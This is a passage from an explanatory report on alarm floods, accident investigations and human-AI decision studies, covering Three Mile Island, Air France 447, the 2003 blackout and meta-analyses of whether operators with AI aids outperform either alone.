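Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Penda's clinics handle about 400,000 visits a year, so they could reach that number within months if they continued to assign AI Consult at random. Finding out what happened to the patients afterwards would be harder. In the earlier study, Penda's routine follow-up calls reached only 39% of patients. The trial lost contact with very few patients, but it relied on research staff who kept calling until patients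 answered, and its organisers decided against extending it because of the work and cost.

Short pilots are cheaper and can show whether a tool fits into the working day. In a pilot at Stanford, a language model drafted summaries of patients' hospital stays overnight. Doctors' exhaustion scores fell. The doctors saved 2.9 minutes on average but believed they had saved more. Editing a draft may be less tiring than writing one from scratch, even if it takes nearly as long. A hospital that relied on doctors' own estimates would overstate the time saved. The Penda survey should also be read with caution, because although every clinician who responded said that AI Consult improved their care, more than a third of those with access to it did not respond.

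Usage logs cover far more decisions than a pilot and record what people do rather than what they remember doing, but they rarely record why. For example, Singh and colleagues studied security analysts' queries to a language model and found that the analysts rarely asked it for a recommendation. The analysts may have wanted to keep control of the decision, or they may have found the model's recommendations unhelpful.

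Approval rates are even easier to misread. A coding agent, which is an AI system that writes and runs software, may ask the user's permission before it takes certain actions. Suppose it asks about 1,000 actions, 50 of which would cause damage, and the user approves 950. The approval rate is 95% whether the user refused exactly the 50 harmful actions or refused 50 at random, which would have stopped only two or three of the harmful ones.

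To tell these users apart, someone has to judge the requests independently, as the doctors did with Penda's notes. A company could have experts review a random sample of approvals, or insert harmless test requests that a careful user should refuse. Shadow mode instead shows what people would have done without the system's help. Penda needed shadow mode to learn that its first alerts were changing almost nothing, and the doctors' ratings to learn how many errors had received a green tick.

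## Alarm records and accident investigations

Refineries, power stations and hospitals log their alarms automatically, so researchers can count how many an operator received in any ten-minute period. After an accident, investigators combine the log with interviews, recordings and sensor data to reconstruct what the operators saw. Their reports cover disasters too rare to show up in experiments and trials.

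### How one fault sets off a flood

Suppose the pump stops in the water tank system from the section on work analysis. An alarm reports the stopped pump, and others follow for low inflow and low pressure in the pipe. Customers keep drawing water, so the falling tank level triggers a "low" alarm and then a "very low" alarm. The heater switches off to avoid running dry, which triggers another alarm, and alarms for cold water and low outflow follow. The operator now has eight alarms for one fault. If the list puts the newest alarm first, the stopped pump's alarm is at the bottom.

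In a large plant, each unit feeds others, so a problem in one can also set off alarms in the units it feeds. An alarm may also switch on and off several times a minute, for example when water in a tank sloshes around the level that triggers it. Engineers call this chattering.

Older control rooms limited the number of alarms by accident. Each alarm needed its own wiring and a light on a crowded panel, so engineers sometimes had to remove an old alarm to add a new one. Computerised control made alarms almost free to add, and installers often set them at 20% and 80% of an instrument's range out of habit.

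A fire in September 2022 killed two workers at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigated and reported more than 3,700 alarms in the 12 hours before the fire, or about one every 12 seconds (*U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire*). The worst ten minutes had 281 alarms, according to AIHA (2024), an association of workplace health specialists. The CSB found that the alarms overwhelmed and distracted the operators, who responded late or wrongly to critical ones.

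CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) lists overflow prevention, the handling of abnormal situations and learning from earlier incidents as safety issues, in addition to the alarm flood. The operators had no procedure for dealing with liquid in the drum involved, so even with a shorter alarm list, they would have had no instructions to follow.

### How many alarms are too many

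ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, and IEC 62682, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, are closely related standards that set targets for industrial alarms. The second edition of IEC 62682 is *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022). The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide by chemical engineers, lists the standards' targets and suggests levels that should count as poor.

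| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes, for one operator's console | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Less than 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Alarms that have stayed on for a long time, such as a day | Fewer than 5 | More than 20 |

Under one definition, an alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five arrive in ten minutes.

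The targets are based on estimates of how long an alarm takes to handle. An average of one alarm every ten minutes gives an operator time to assess the problem, act and see the process recover. Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine, reports that operators may manage ten alarms in ten minutes for a short time if the alarms are simple. The target average equals 144 alarms a day, but the magazine reports that thousands a day are common in the chemical industry.

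A monthly average can hide an alarm flood. exida's *evaluating alarm system performance in a multi operator control room* quotes ISA-18.2 as recommending that plants calculate the average from a month of data. A target of one alarm every ten minutes allows 4,320 in a 30-day month, so a console could receive all 3,700 of Toledo's alarms in one night and still meet the target if the rest of the month was quiet. Twelve hours of flooding, about 1.7% of the month, would exceed the flood measure's limit, but that limit still allows about seven hours a month, all of which could come during a single emergency.

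### Removing, ranking, grouping and suppressing alarms

ISA (2022) defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. By this definition, a signal that calls for no action should not be an alarm, although the system can still record it. Engineers and operators review each alarm in a process called rationalisation. They ask what could go wrong, what the operator should do and how urgent the response is, and they remove any alarm for which nobody can name an action.

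A full review takes a lot of work, so the IChemE Safety Centre suggests that existing plants could start with the "bad actors", the alarms that repeat most often. Engineers can stop some chattering by requiring a reading to move well clear of the limit before the alarm resets. In the tank, for instance, an alarm that sounds at 20% full might not reset until the level reaches 25%. Engineers can also apply proposed settings to the previous month's log to see how many alarms would have sounded. A log from a quiet month would be a poor test, because most alarm systems fail during upsets.

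Boston Medical Center reduced the alarms on a ward for heart patients. The monitors had been sounding warnings for minor changes in heart rhythm, many of which corrected themselves. Staff removed those warnings, widened the heart-rate limits and kept sounds for changes that a nurse had to deal with. Audible alarms fell by 89%, from about 88,000 a week to about 10,000. The hospital reported no harm from the change, though a trial on one ward is too small to rule out rare deaths.

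The Toledo refinery's new owner now measures alarm floods daily and monthly and reviews every console that exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes, according to a CSB follow-up. These records could show whether floods become rarer.

Setting priorities doesn't remove any alarms, but it helps operators decide where to start. The standards recommend giving about 80% of alarms low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. In a flood of 100 alarms with these proportions, an operator could begin with the five high-priority ones. However, engineers set the priorities in advance, so an alarm that is usually minor will still rank low when it signals a serious problem.

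Grouping places alarms under the fault that caused them. In the tank example, the operator would see one entry for the stopped pump and could open it to see the other seven alarms. The software needs a model of which faults cause which alarms, and it can group alarms incorrectly when two faults occur together. If the tank is also leaking, the software may place the low-level alarm under the stopped pump, and the operator may not learn of the leak. Airbus aircraft rank failures in three classes and show the most serious first, but the engine failure on the Qantas flight in 2010 still produced more than 80 alerts, which took the crew over an hour to work through.

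Another method suppresses alarms that are irrelevant in the plant's current state. A low-flow alarm is useful when a pump should be running, but not when staff have turned it off for repairs. However, if the software still lists the pump as under repair after staff have restarted it, a real loss of flow will raise no alarm. Operators can also "shelve" an alarm, which silences it for a limited time. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends counting shelved alarms, since an operator who shelves many of them is in effect adding a second filter that was not part of the system's design.

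Some alarms distract people who don't need to respond to them. exida describes a control room where three operators share a horn, so each has to check whether every new alarm is theirs. Giving each console its own tone makes this check unnecessary and hides no information.

### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue can slow people's responses as well as lead them to ignore alarms. Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses in a children's hospital in Philadelphia to measure this delay. About 87% of the alarms from patients' monitors in intensive care, and 99% of those on an ordinary ward, required no action. The more of these alarms a nurse had received in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one.

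Nurses who hear many alarms may also have sicker patients and less time, which could explain part of the delay. The delay can also be reasonable. If one alarm in 100 needs action and each takes a minute to check, a nurse who checks them all spends 100 minutes for every one that needs action. But the nurse can't tell in advance which alarm needs action, so the patient who needs help waits as long as the others.

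Alarm fatigue also featured in the investigation of a train collision that killed nine people in Washington, DC, in 2009. A faulty track circuit had failed to detect a stopped train. The control system generated alerts about faulty circuits, but dispatchers received about 8,000 of them a week, or one every 76 seconds. Federal investigators concluded that this rate would have thoroughly desensitised the dispatchers. Unlike the hospital study, the investigation counted the alerts and inferred their effect on behaviour.

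### Three Mile Island and Milford Haven

In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape for more than two hours. The reactor lost over a third of its water in the first 100 minutes. Unaware of the loss, the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that operators had no way to suppress the unimportant alarms among the more than 100 that went off in the first few minutes of the accident. A shift supervisor testified that at least 52 alarms had always been lit, even in normal operation. Today's target is fewer than five long-standing alarms.

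The control room also did not show two facts that the operators needed. A light on the panel went out when the valve lost the electric power that opened it. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but no indicator showed its actual position. The panel also displayed the cooling water's pressure and temperature, but not that the water was turning to steam at that combination. Water at 300°C is liquid at 150 atmospheres, roughly the plant's normal pressure, but boils if the pressure falls to about 85, so an operator watching only the temperature might see nothing wrong.

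Removing 99 of the 100 alarms would therefore have left the operators with the same misleading light. The accident, a famous example of too many alarms, is at least as good an example of missing information. The US nuclear regulator later required plants to show the actual position of such valves and how close the cooling water was to boiling. It also required a compact display of the readings most important to safety.

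Other investigations had blamed operator error. The commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but thought that blaming them missed the underlying causes, which included poor training and confusing procedures. Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer had also warned that operators at another plant had made the same mistake. The commission recommended no single remedy for these problems, but its members agreed that a few inexpensive changes to the control room would have made the accident much easier to manage.

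In July 1994, lightning started a fire at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and disturbed several units. Operators kept one of them running. A valve in that unit was stuck shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing in with no normal way out and eventually filled a drum in the system that burns off waste gas. A pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

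In the last 11 minutes, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that 87% of the system's 2,040 alarms had high priority, so the ranking barely helped operators choose between them. The displays also had no overview where operators could compare how much liquid was entering the unit with how much was leaving. Such an overview would have been a real-world version of the water balance that Vicente and Rasmussen's approach puts on screen.

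The Health and Safety Executive recommended limiting alarms to a number operators could handle, making safety-critical ones stand out, and adding overviews that include these balances. The balances might have helped more in this accident than the alarm changes, because the upset lasted about five hours and operators had much longer to notice liquid building up than to read the final 275 alarms. In 1999, an association of equipment users published EEMUA 191, an alarm guide that later standards drew on.

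### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed probes of an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilot at the controls raised the nose until the wings stalled, meaning they no longer produced enough lift. The aircraft fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

The stall warning depended on the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing. If every speed measurement fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle as invalid and the warning stopped. This rule makes sense on the ground, where there is too little airflow to align the sensors that measure the angle. During the stall, however, the nose was so high that the measured speed fell below 60 knots while the aircraft was dropping at about 10,000 feet a minute.

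The warning stopped just as the stall worsened. When a pilot later correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose, the angle-of-attack reading became valid again and the warning came back. A pilot who took the sound as feedback would have learned to keep the nose up. The instruments did not display the angle of attack, which would have revealed the stall.

According to the BEA, France's air accident investigators, the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds before it stopped, and neither pilot mentioned it. Its later absence therefore can't explain how the stall began. Better warning logic would have helped only if the crew had started to believe the warning later in the fall.

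Within months, regulators had airlines replace that model of speed probe. The BEA later recommended reviewing how the stall warning works when measured speeds are very low, and asked regulators to consider requiring an angle-of-attack display.

### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a power failure that spread from Ohio left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without electricity. Operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, had spent much of the afternoon without knowing that their alarms were not working. The timeline comes from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*.

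| Time | Event | What reached the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalls | Alarms stop, with no notice of a failure |
| 14:27 | A major line disconnects briefly | A neighbouring company phones about it at 14:32 |
| 14:54 | The backup computer fails as well | An automatic page goes to computer staff, who do not tell the operators |
| 15:05 | A second major line fails | No alarm |
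| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main computer | Alarms are still frozen, and nobody checks with the operators |
| 15:32 | A third major line fails | No alarm |
| 15:41 | The first line fails for good | No alarm |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that the alarms are not working | |

The alarm software had stalled on one event, and new data piled up behind it. When the main computer failed, the backup took over all its programs, including the stalled one, and failed 13 minutes later. Paper charts in the control room kept scrolling, but their pens drew a flat line at the last value received. Screens that normally refreshed every 1 to 3 seconds took up to 59 seconds.

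Most of the underlying data was still accurate, and the operators could have looked up the state of each line if they had known they needed to. But the alarm filter had failed, and they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong, so they rejected correct information from people who called. When the neighbouring company phoned about the first line, the operator found no alarm for it and dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. Other calls came from a nuclear plant, field staff and regional coordinators.

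MISO, which coordinated the regional grid, missed the line that failed at 15:05 even though its alarms were working. Its screens showed that certain circuit breakers had opened, but operators could not click on the alarm to see which line the breakers belonged to and had to look it up. At about the same time, another program was listing several hundred possible violations of safety limits. MISO staff discovered the failed line that evening, when they went through the breaker log. Grouping the breaker alarms under the words "line lost" might have made the failure obvious.

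MISO also had software that estimated the state of the whole grid, but it was not working properly, partly because a line elsewhere in Ohio had failed. The task force found in simulations that losing that line had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's system. However, the loss helped prevent MISO from seeing which lines were in danger.

### When silence has two meanings

An alarm system can be silent because nothing is wrong or because it has stopped working. FirstEnergy's system had no way to show operators which was true, although its alarm software had failed before. Air France's pilots faced the same ambiguity when the stall warning stopped.

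Silence is stronger evidence that an alarm system has failed when alarms normally sound often. Suppose alarms arrive at random, six an hour on average, and the system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dead during any given hour. A working system would be silent for a whole hour only about once in 400 hours, so after an hour of silence the chance that the system is dead is about 29%. If alarms normally arrive once every two hours, an hour of silence is common, and the chance is below 0.2%. Real alarms come in bursts, so the true figures would differ. Removing useless alarms therefore makes a dead alarm system harder to notice, so a plant that does this has more need of a separate check that the system is working.

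NERC, which sets reliability rules for the North American grid, now requires grid operators in *TOP-010-1* to have a monitor that notifies them when the alarm processor fails. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives the example of a "heartbeat" monitor, which raises an alert when a regular signal doesn't arrive. It adds that a stalled alarm processor must not be able to stop the monitor too.

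When FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted the main computer at 15:08, diagnostics confirmed that every expected program was running, but the alarm program produced no alarms. A monitor that checked only whether the program was running would also have missed the failure. A better test would feed in an artificial fault every minute or so and check that an alarm appears on the operator's screen. Penda's green tick serves a similar purpose for clinicians by distinguishing "checked, no concerns" from "no answer yet".

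The failed alarms do not fully explain the blackout. The three lines failed because they touched overgrown trees, one of them while carrying only 44% of its rated load. FirstEnergy did not routinely study what would happen if it lost another line or power station, so its operators might not have understood how serious the alarms were even if they had received them. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and blames what the responsible people and organisations decided and failed to do. But a working alarm at 15:05 would have given the operators about 26 minutes to act before the next line failed.

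### The helicopter attack in Afghanistan

The helicopter strike that killed 23 civilians in February 2010 is harder to classify. A drone crew had followed the victims' three vehicles for hours. Army officials later blamed information overload and said there had been evidence of children in the vehicles. According to the news report that Zak and colleagues quote, the drone's operators "did not adequately focus on them amid the swirl of data". On this account, the decisive fact was available but hard to pick out from the other data, as at Milford Haven.

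The military's own investigation, led by Major General Timothy McHale, put more weight on how the crew used the information. It criticised the crew's reporting as inaccurate and unprofessional and found they had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not hostile. Transcripts support this account. When video analysts in Florida reported seeing a child, members of the drone crew disputed it. The investigation also faulted command posts for failing to analyse the information they received. The ground commander who approved the strike never had a clear understanding of who was in the vehicles.

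Both accounts could be partly true, since a crew with too much to follow may hold on to its first impression, but the remedies differ. Highlighting the analysts' messages might help a crew that overlooked them, but a crew that read and disputed them needs different training, or a rule that sends such reports straight to the commander. The military responded mainly with reprimands and training. Zak and colleagues cite the attack as a reason for building their map filter, but a filtered map would not have shown the evidence of children, which was in the video and the analysts' messages.

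### Hindsight and missing successes

Investigators can pick out which of Milford Haven's 275 alarms mattered because they know that an explosion followed. The operators had to do so in 11 minutes, without knowing that an explosion was coming. An item's obvious importance in a report is therefore weak evidence that a filter could have chosen it at the time.

Investigators can sometimes test how equipment would have behaved under different conditions. The blackout task force built a simulation of the eastern grid with more than 57,000 transmission lines and matched it to readings from over 1,500 places. The task force found that if one power station unit had still been running, the loss of the line at 15:05 would not have left any other line at risk of exceeding its emergency limit. Nobody has a comparable simulation of the operators, so investigators can only guess whether they would have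 cut power to some customers in time if an alarm had sounded.

Accident reports also leave out upsets that ended safely, so they can't establish on their own how dangerous alarm floods are, though floods may well be dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an industry has 1,000 serious upsets a year, 900 of them with floods. Ten upsets end in accidents, and nine of those ten involve floods. Someone who reads only the accident reports finds floods in 90% of them and may conclude that floods cause accidents, even though the risk of an accident is 1% with or without a flood.

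Accident records leave out the cases in which an alarm filter worked. If a filter hides 200 useless alarms and the operator spots a stuck valve as a result, the shift ends normally and nobody writes a report. The records also leave out cases in which a filter hid something important but the operator was lucky.

Companies could fill part of this gap by comparing upsets in their own logs that ended well with those that ended badly. They would need data on what operators did, which ISA's guidance on measuring alarm systems does not cover. A plant can therefore follow that guidance and report fewer alarm floods each month without knowing whether its operators respond any better.

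Investigating accidents one at a time can make alarm floods worse. Each time, investigators find something the operators didn't know, and the natural remedy is to add an alarm for it. In the early years of computerised control, most operating mistakes led to a new alarm, and safety reviewers usually asked for several more. Each alarm could be justified by the case that prompted it, but operators received all of them at once during the next upset.

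## Pooled results: whether operator and system together beat either alone

An accident report or a trial usually covers one system, so researchers pool many experiments to learn whether people generally gain from working with an automatic aid. Most of these aids give advice instead of filtering a display, but for both kinds the question is how well operator and system decide together compared with each alone.

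### Two standards

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) distinguish "human augmentation", in which people do better with the system than without it, from "human-AI synergy", in which the combination does better than either the person or the system alone.

Suppose a system rates aircraft by threat and dims those with low ratings. It helps operators, who classify 70% of aircraft correctly without it and 80% with it. But a program that treated every aircraft above a certain rating as a threat would be right 85% of the time. The table adds two real examples that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, from experiments with the same design and equally accurate AI.

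| Task | Person alone | System alone | Together | Better than the person? | Better than both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying aircraft (invented) | 70% | 85% | 80% | Yes | No |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Yes | No |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | Yes | Yes |

The first standard applies if law or safety rules require a person to decide. Otherwise, the second applies, because it shows whether involving a person reduces accuracy.

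Average accuracy can hide rare but very serious mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that keeping people involved may be worthwhile if they prevent such mistakes, even where the AI is more accurate overall.

### What the pooled experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues collected 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the usual spread of scores. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.23, with a plausible range of 0.07 to 0.39.

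About 85% of the comparisons involved choosing between fixed options, as operators often do. In these tasks, the person and system together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. When people created something, such as text or an image, the combination did better by 0.19, though that gain could be due to chance.

The result depended more on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54, although people still did much better with the AI's help than without it.

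In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. The two real examples fit this explanation. If the person's mistakes in identifying birds were independent of the AI's, at least one of them would be right about 95% of the time, so people who reached 90% were choosing well between the two. People who spotted fake reviews only 55% of the time were barely better than chance and had little basis for overruling the AI.

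On average, neither explanations of the AI's answers nor statements of its confidence made a significant difference. But pilots in the icing experiment stalled less often when they saw the aid's current confidence. Both results can be true because an average over many tasks combines good confidence estimates with poor ones.

The averages are a poor guide to any particular control room because results varied enormously between experiments. The gain over people alone may also be overestimated, since Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies showing such gains were more likely to be published. The second standard is strict because it compares the combination with whichever of the operator or system did better alone, and a manager choosing between them in advance could choose wrongly.

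### Newer systems

Most of the AI systems in those experiments classified things or made predictions rather than generating text. The shortfall might have been temporary, since the experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken separately, showed no overall effect in either direction (*Confirmation bias*, 2025).

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from newer experiments in 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the comparisons also measured the AI alone, and in those, people with AI fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Excluding experiments with unusual results reduces the shortfall to 0.20.

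AI agents found and read the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. The update includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many of the models it covers are well behind today's. If AI keeps improving and people keep using it the same way, the earlier pattern suggests that the gap between the combination and the AI alone will widen.

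Combinations did better on both standards when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The studies that divided tasks this way may also have differed from the rest in other ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as something to test in further experiments. It is encouraging for filters because they also divide the work, with the system sorting the information and the operator deciding.

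Results can also depend on how researchers measure the AI's performance alone. Two papers that build on the same benchmark, ChatBench, disagree about whether people with GPT-4o outperform GPT-4o alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that they do, and that people answered 55.5% of questions correctly on their own. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, conclude that GPT-4o alone beats the combination. One possible reason is that an AI model's score varies with how researchers put the questions to it. Kong and colleagues also reach their conclusion by fitting a mathematical model of how people combine evidence.

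### Routine work and breakdowns

Average accuracy can hide the difference between performance when the system works and when it fails. Eighteen experiments since 1990 compared smaller and larger amounts of automation in tasks such as air traffic control and drone supervision. "More" automation meant that the system took over a later stage of the work, such as choosing an action, or did more within a stage. The table shows the average correlation, from −1 to 1, between the amount of automation and each outcome.

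| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and operators took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |

With more automation, people did better in routine work and worse after a breakdown. The results for situation awareness and workload were borderline. Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the correlations are based on which conditions differed significantly. They show how consistently an outcome rose or fell, but not how large the change was.

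The trade-off looked sharpest in the six experiments comparing systems that analyse information with systems that also choose an action. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, but only two of the six experiments measured the latter. The six also include the aircraft-identification, icing and command-and-control experiments on status and recommendation displays, so this result does not independently confirm their findings.

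A filter that only selects or analyses information is on the safer side of this boundary. But in these experiments the systems broke down completely, and operators had to take over the whole task. When a filter hides one important item, the operator gets no such signal to take over.

### Why people lose part of the benefit

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested 227 professional radiologists on chest X-rays. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with an AI's estimate of how likely each disease was, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The AI had no access to the history. The researchers judged every diagnosis against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists, which is a good standard but can be wrong.

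The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not improve their diagnoses on average, even though they moved their own estimates toward the AI's. Their diagnoses improved when the AI's estimates were very confident and got worse when they were uncertain. Seeing the clinical history did improve their diagnoses.

According to Agarwal and colleagues, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its estimate as separate from their own judgement, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Giving the AI too little weight would, on its own, only waste some of its value, but treating its estimate as separate can make a diagnosis worse than it would have been without the AI. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is best to leave most cases either to a radiologist without AI or to the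 AI alone.

People in experiments have little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the first pooled analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback.

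When the AI explained its answers but people got no feedback, the person and AI together did worse than whichever did better alone, by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.3, though that gain could be due to chance. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain the result. If feedback does matter, filters have a particular problem, because operators rarely find out what a filter wrongly hid.

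### Counting the same evidence twice

This calculation shows how accurate advice can mislead an operator. Suppose a vehicle is equally likely to be hostile or harmless. The operator then sees its speed, which is three times as likely for a hostile vehicle as for a harmless one. That makes the odds 3 to 1 that the vehicle is hostile, or a 75% chance.

An advisory system uses the same speed reading and a camera image that the operator has not seen. The image is twice as likely if the vehicle is harmless as if it is hostile, which reduces the odds that the vehicle is hostile to 3 to 2. The system displays "60% hostile", which is correct given both pieces of evidence.

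An operator who treats the 60% as separate evidence multiplies 3 to 1 by 3 to 2 and gets 9 to 2, or about 82%. The only new evidence was reassuring, but the operator is now more worried than before because they counted the speed twice. If the display had shown the image instead of the 60%, an operator who read it correctly would have reached the right answer.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* works out when this mistake outweighs the benefit of the advice. The answer depends mainly on the overlap, the share of the system's evidence that the person already has. The table applies the paper's formulas to an invented case in which an operator estimates a distance from four equally informative readings and prior knowledge worth one more reading. Without advice, the operator's average squared error is 0.20.

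| Readings behind the system's advice | System alone | With advice, allowing for overlap | With advice, double counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 new | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 1 new, 1 the operator has | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 2 the operator has | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 4 the operator has | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The system in the last row is much more accurate alone than the one in the first row, but it gives the operator no new information, and double counting slightly increases the operator's error. The system in the first row cuts that error by more than a quarter because both of its readings are new to the operator.

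In this model, advice always helps people who count shared evidence twice if less than half of the system's evidence overlaps with theirs. With more overlap, advice helps only if the system is strong enough, and a weak system makes their decisions worse. If the overlap is very high, the person and system together can never beat the better of the two alone.

Kong and colleagues extend the model to yes-or-no decisions and find that a more capable AI can reduce the accuracy of someone who double counts. They also show that the radiologists' two mistakes can partly cancel out, because a person who gives the AI too little weight also gives too little weight to the duplicated evidence. Training people to trust the AI more could therefore make their decisions worse if they still double count.

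In the ChatBench data, 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two AI models. Their accuracy rose by 21 percentage points, although they gave the AI only a little over a quarter of the optimal weight. Kong and colleagues calculate that the optimal weight would have added about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with the weaker model. The AI's evidence overlapped too little with people's own for the data to show clearly whether people counted the shared evidence twice.

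### Finding and showing what people lack

A designer who wants to show people what they lack first has to find out what they already use. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* proposes doing this from records of past decisions and their outcomes:

*Value an item adds = best result achievable from the person's decisions and the item − best result achievable from the person's decisions alone*

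"Best" here refers to an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each combination of decision and item occurs with each outcome. An item adds nothing if people's decisions already make full use of it. Unlike EVRI, the measure does not need a model of what an operator will conclude from a display.

Suppose operators called 100 vehicles hostile and were right about 80 of them. They had taken speed into account and were right about 80% of both the fast and the slow vehicles, so knowing the speed would not improve on their calls. But they had not seen whether each vehicle was sending a friendly radio signal. Of the 70 without a signal, 68 were hostile, but of the 30 with one, only 12 were. Reversing the calls for those 30 would raise the number correct from 80 to 86. The signal is therefore worth showing even if speed is the better overall predictor of hostility.

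The paper applies the measure to an earlier experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. An AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value available from all the information in the data, while people's own decisions contained about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their decisions still contained only about 30%, so they left much of the AI's information unused. They also made too little use of flickering faces, so this would be a good feature to point out to them.

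To highlight such features, the paper adapts SHAP, a common method for showing how much each feature raised or lowered a prediction. For example, SHAP might show that a house's age lowered its predicted price by $7,500. The new version, ILIV-SHAP, instead measures how much each feature adds to the prediction's usefulness beyond the information already in people's own decisions.

The researchers tested it on 421 people recruited online, who each estimated the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's prediction. People saw six facts about each house, but two of these, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, appeared only as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" on altered scales. One AI used all six facts, while the other used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data so that both were about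 equally accurate, with typical errors of 14.3% and 14.5%.

Participants saw no explanation, the usual SHAP figures, or the SHAP figures with ILIV-SHAP highlights on the features that added most to what people knew. With the AI that used all six facts, the results were:

| Explanation | Reduction in average error (percentage points) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.96 | 5.50 to 6.42 |
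| SHAP | 5.88 | 5.47 to 6.28 |
| SHAP with highlights | 6.94 | 6.50 to 7.38 |

The highlights improved the result by about one percentage point, while the SHAP figures alone did not help. Across all three conditions, the AI with more to add reduced error by 6.24 points, and the other AI reduced it by 5.96.

That small advantage seems to come entirely from the highlights. With the other AI, people who saw highlights reduced their error by only 5.31 points. If the groups were about the same size, people using that AI without highlights must have reduced their error by about 6.3 points on average, more than people using the first AI without highlights. New information alone was therefore not enough to make an AI more useful, and highlighting may have done harm when the AI had little to add.

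The researchers disguised two facts so that one AI would know something people did not. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept. Operators in a real control room differ in what they know, so a measure based on their average decisions could highlight the wrong item for a particular person.

### From advice to filters

The measure can help a designer decide what to add or emphasise, but it cannot justify removing information. In the vehicle example, speed added nothing because the operators had already seen it, and a filter that hid it would remove evidence they used in their decisions.

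Filters can also cause double counting. If a system highlights a vehicle because it is moving fast, an operator who notices both the highlight and the speed may treat them as two reasons for concern. A label such as "highlighted for speed" could help by showing that the highlight adds no new evidence, but none of these experiments tested such a label.

Results on advice apply most directly to filters that could also make the decision. A system that rates threats or calculates EVRI already has most of what it needs to choose an action, so designers can test it alone and apply both standards. A map filter that uses only the distance to each symbol cannot decide whether to warn a battalion. The first pooled analysis left out tasks that a person or an AI could not do alone, so its finding that combinations fall short provides little evidence about such a filter. A fairer test would compare operators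 using the filter with two other groups, one using the full display and one using a much simpler filter.

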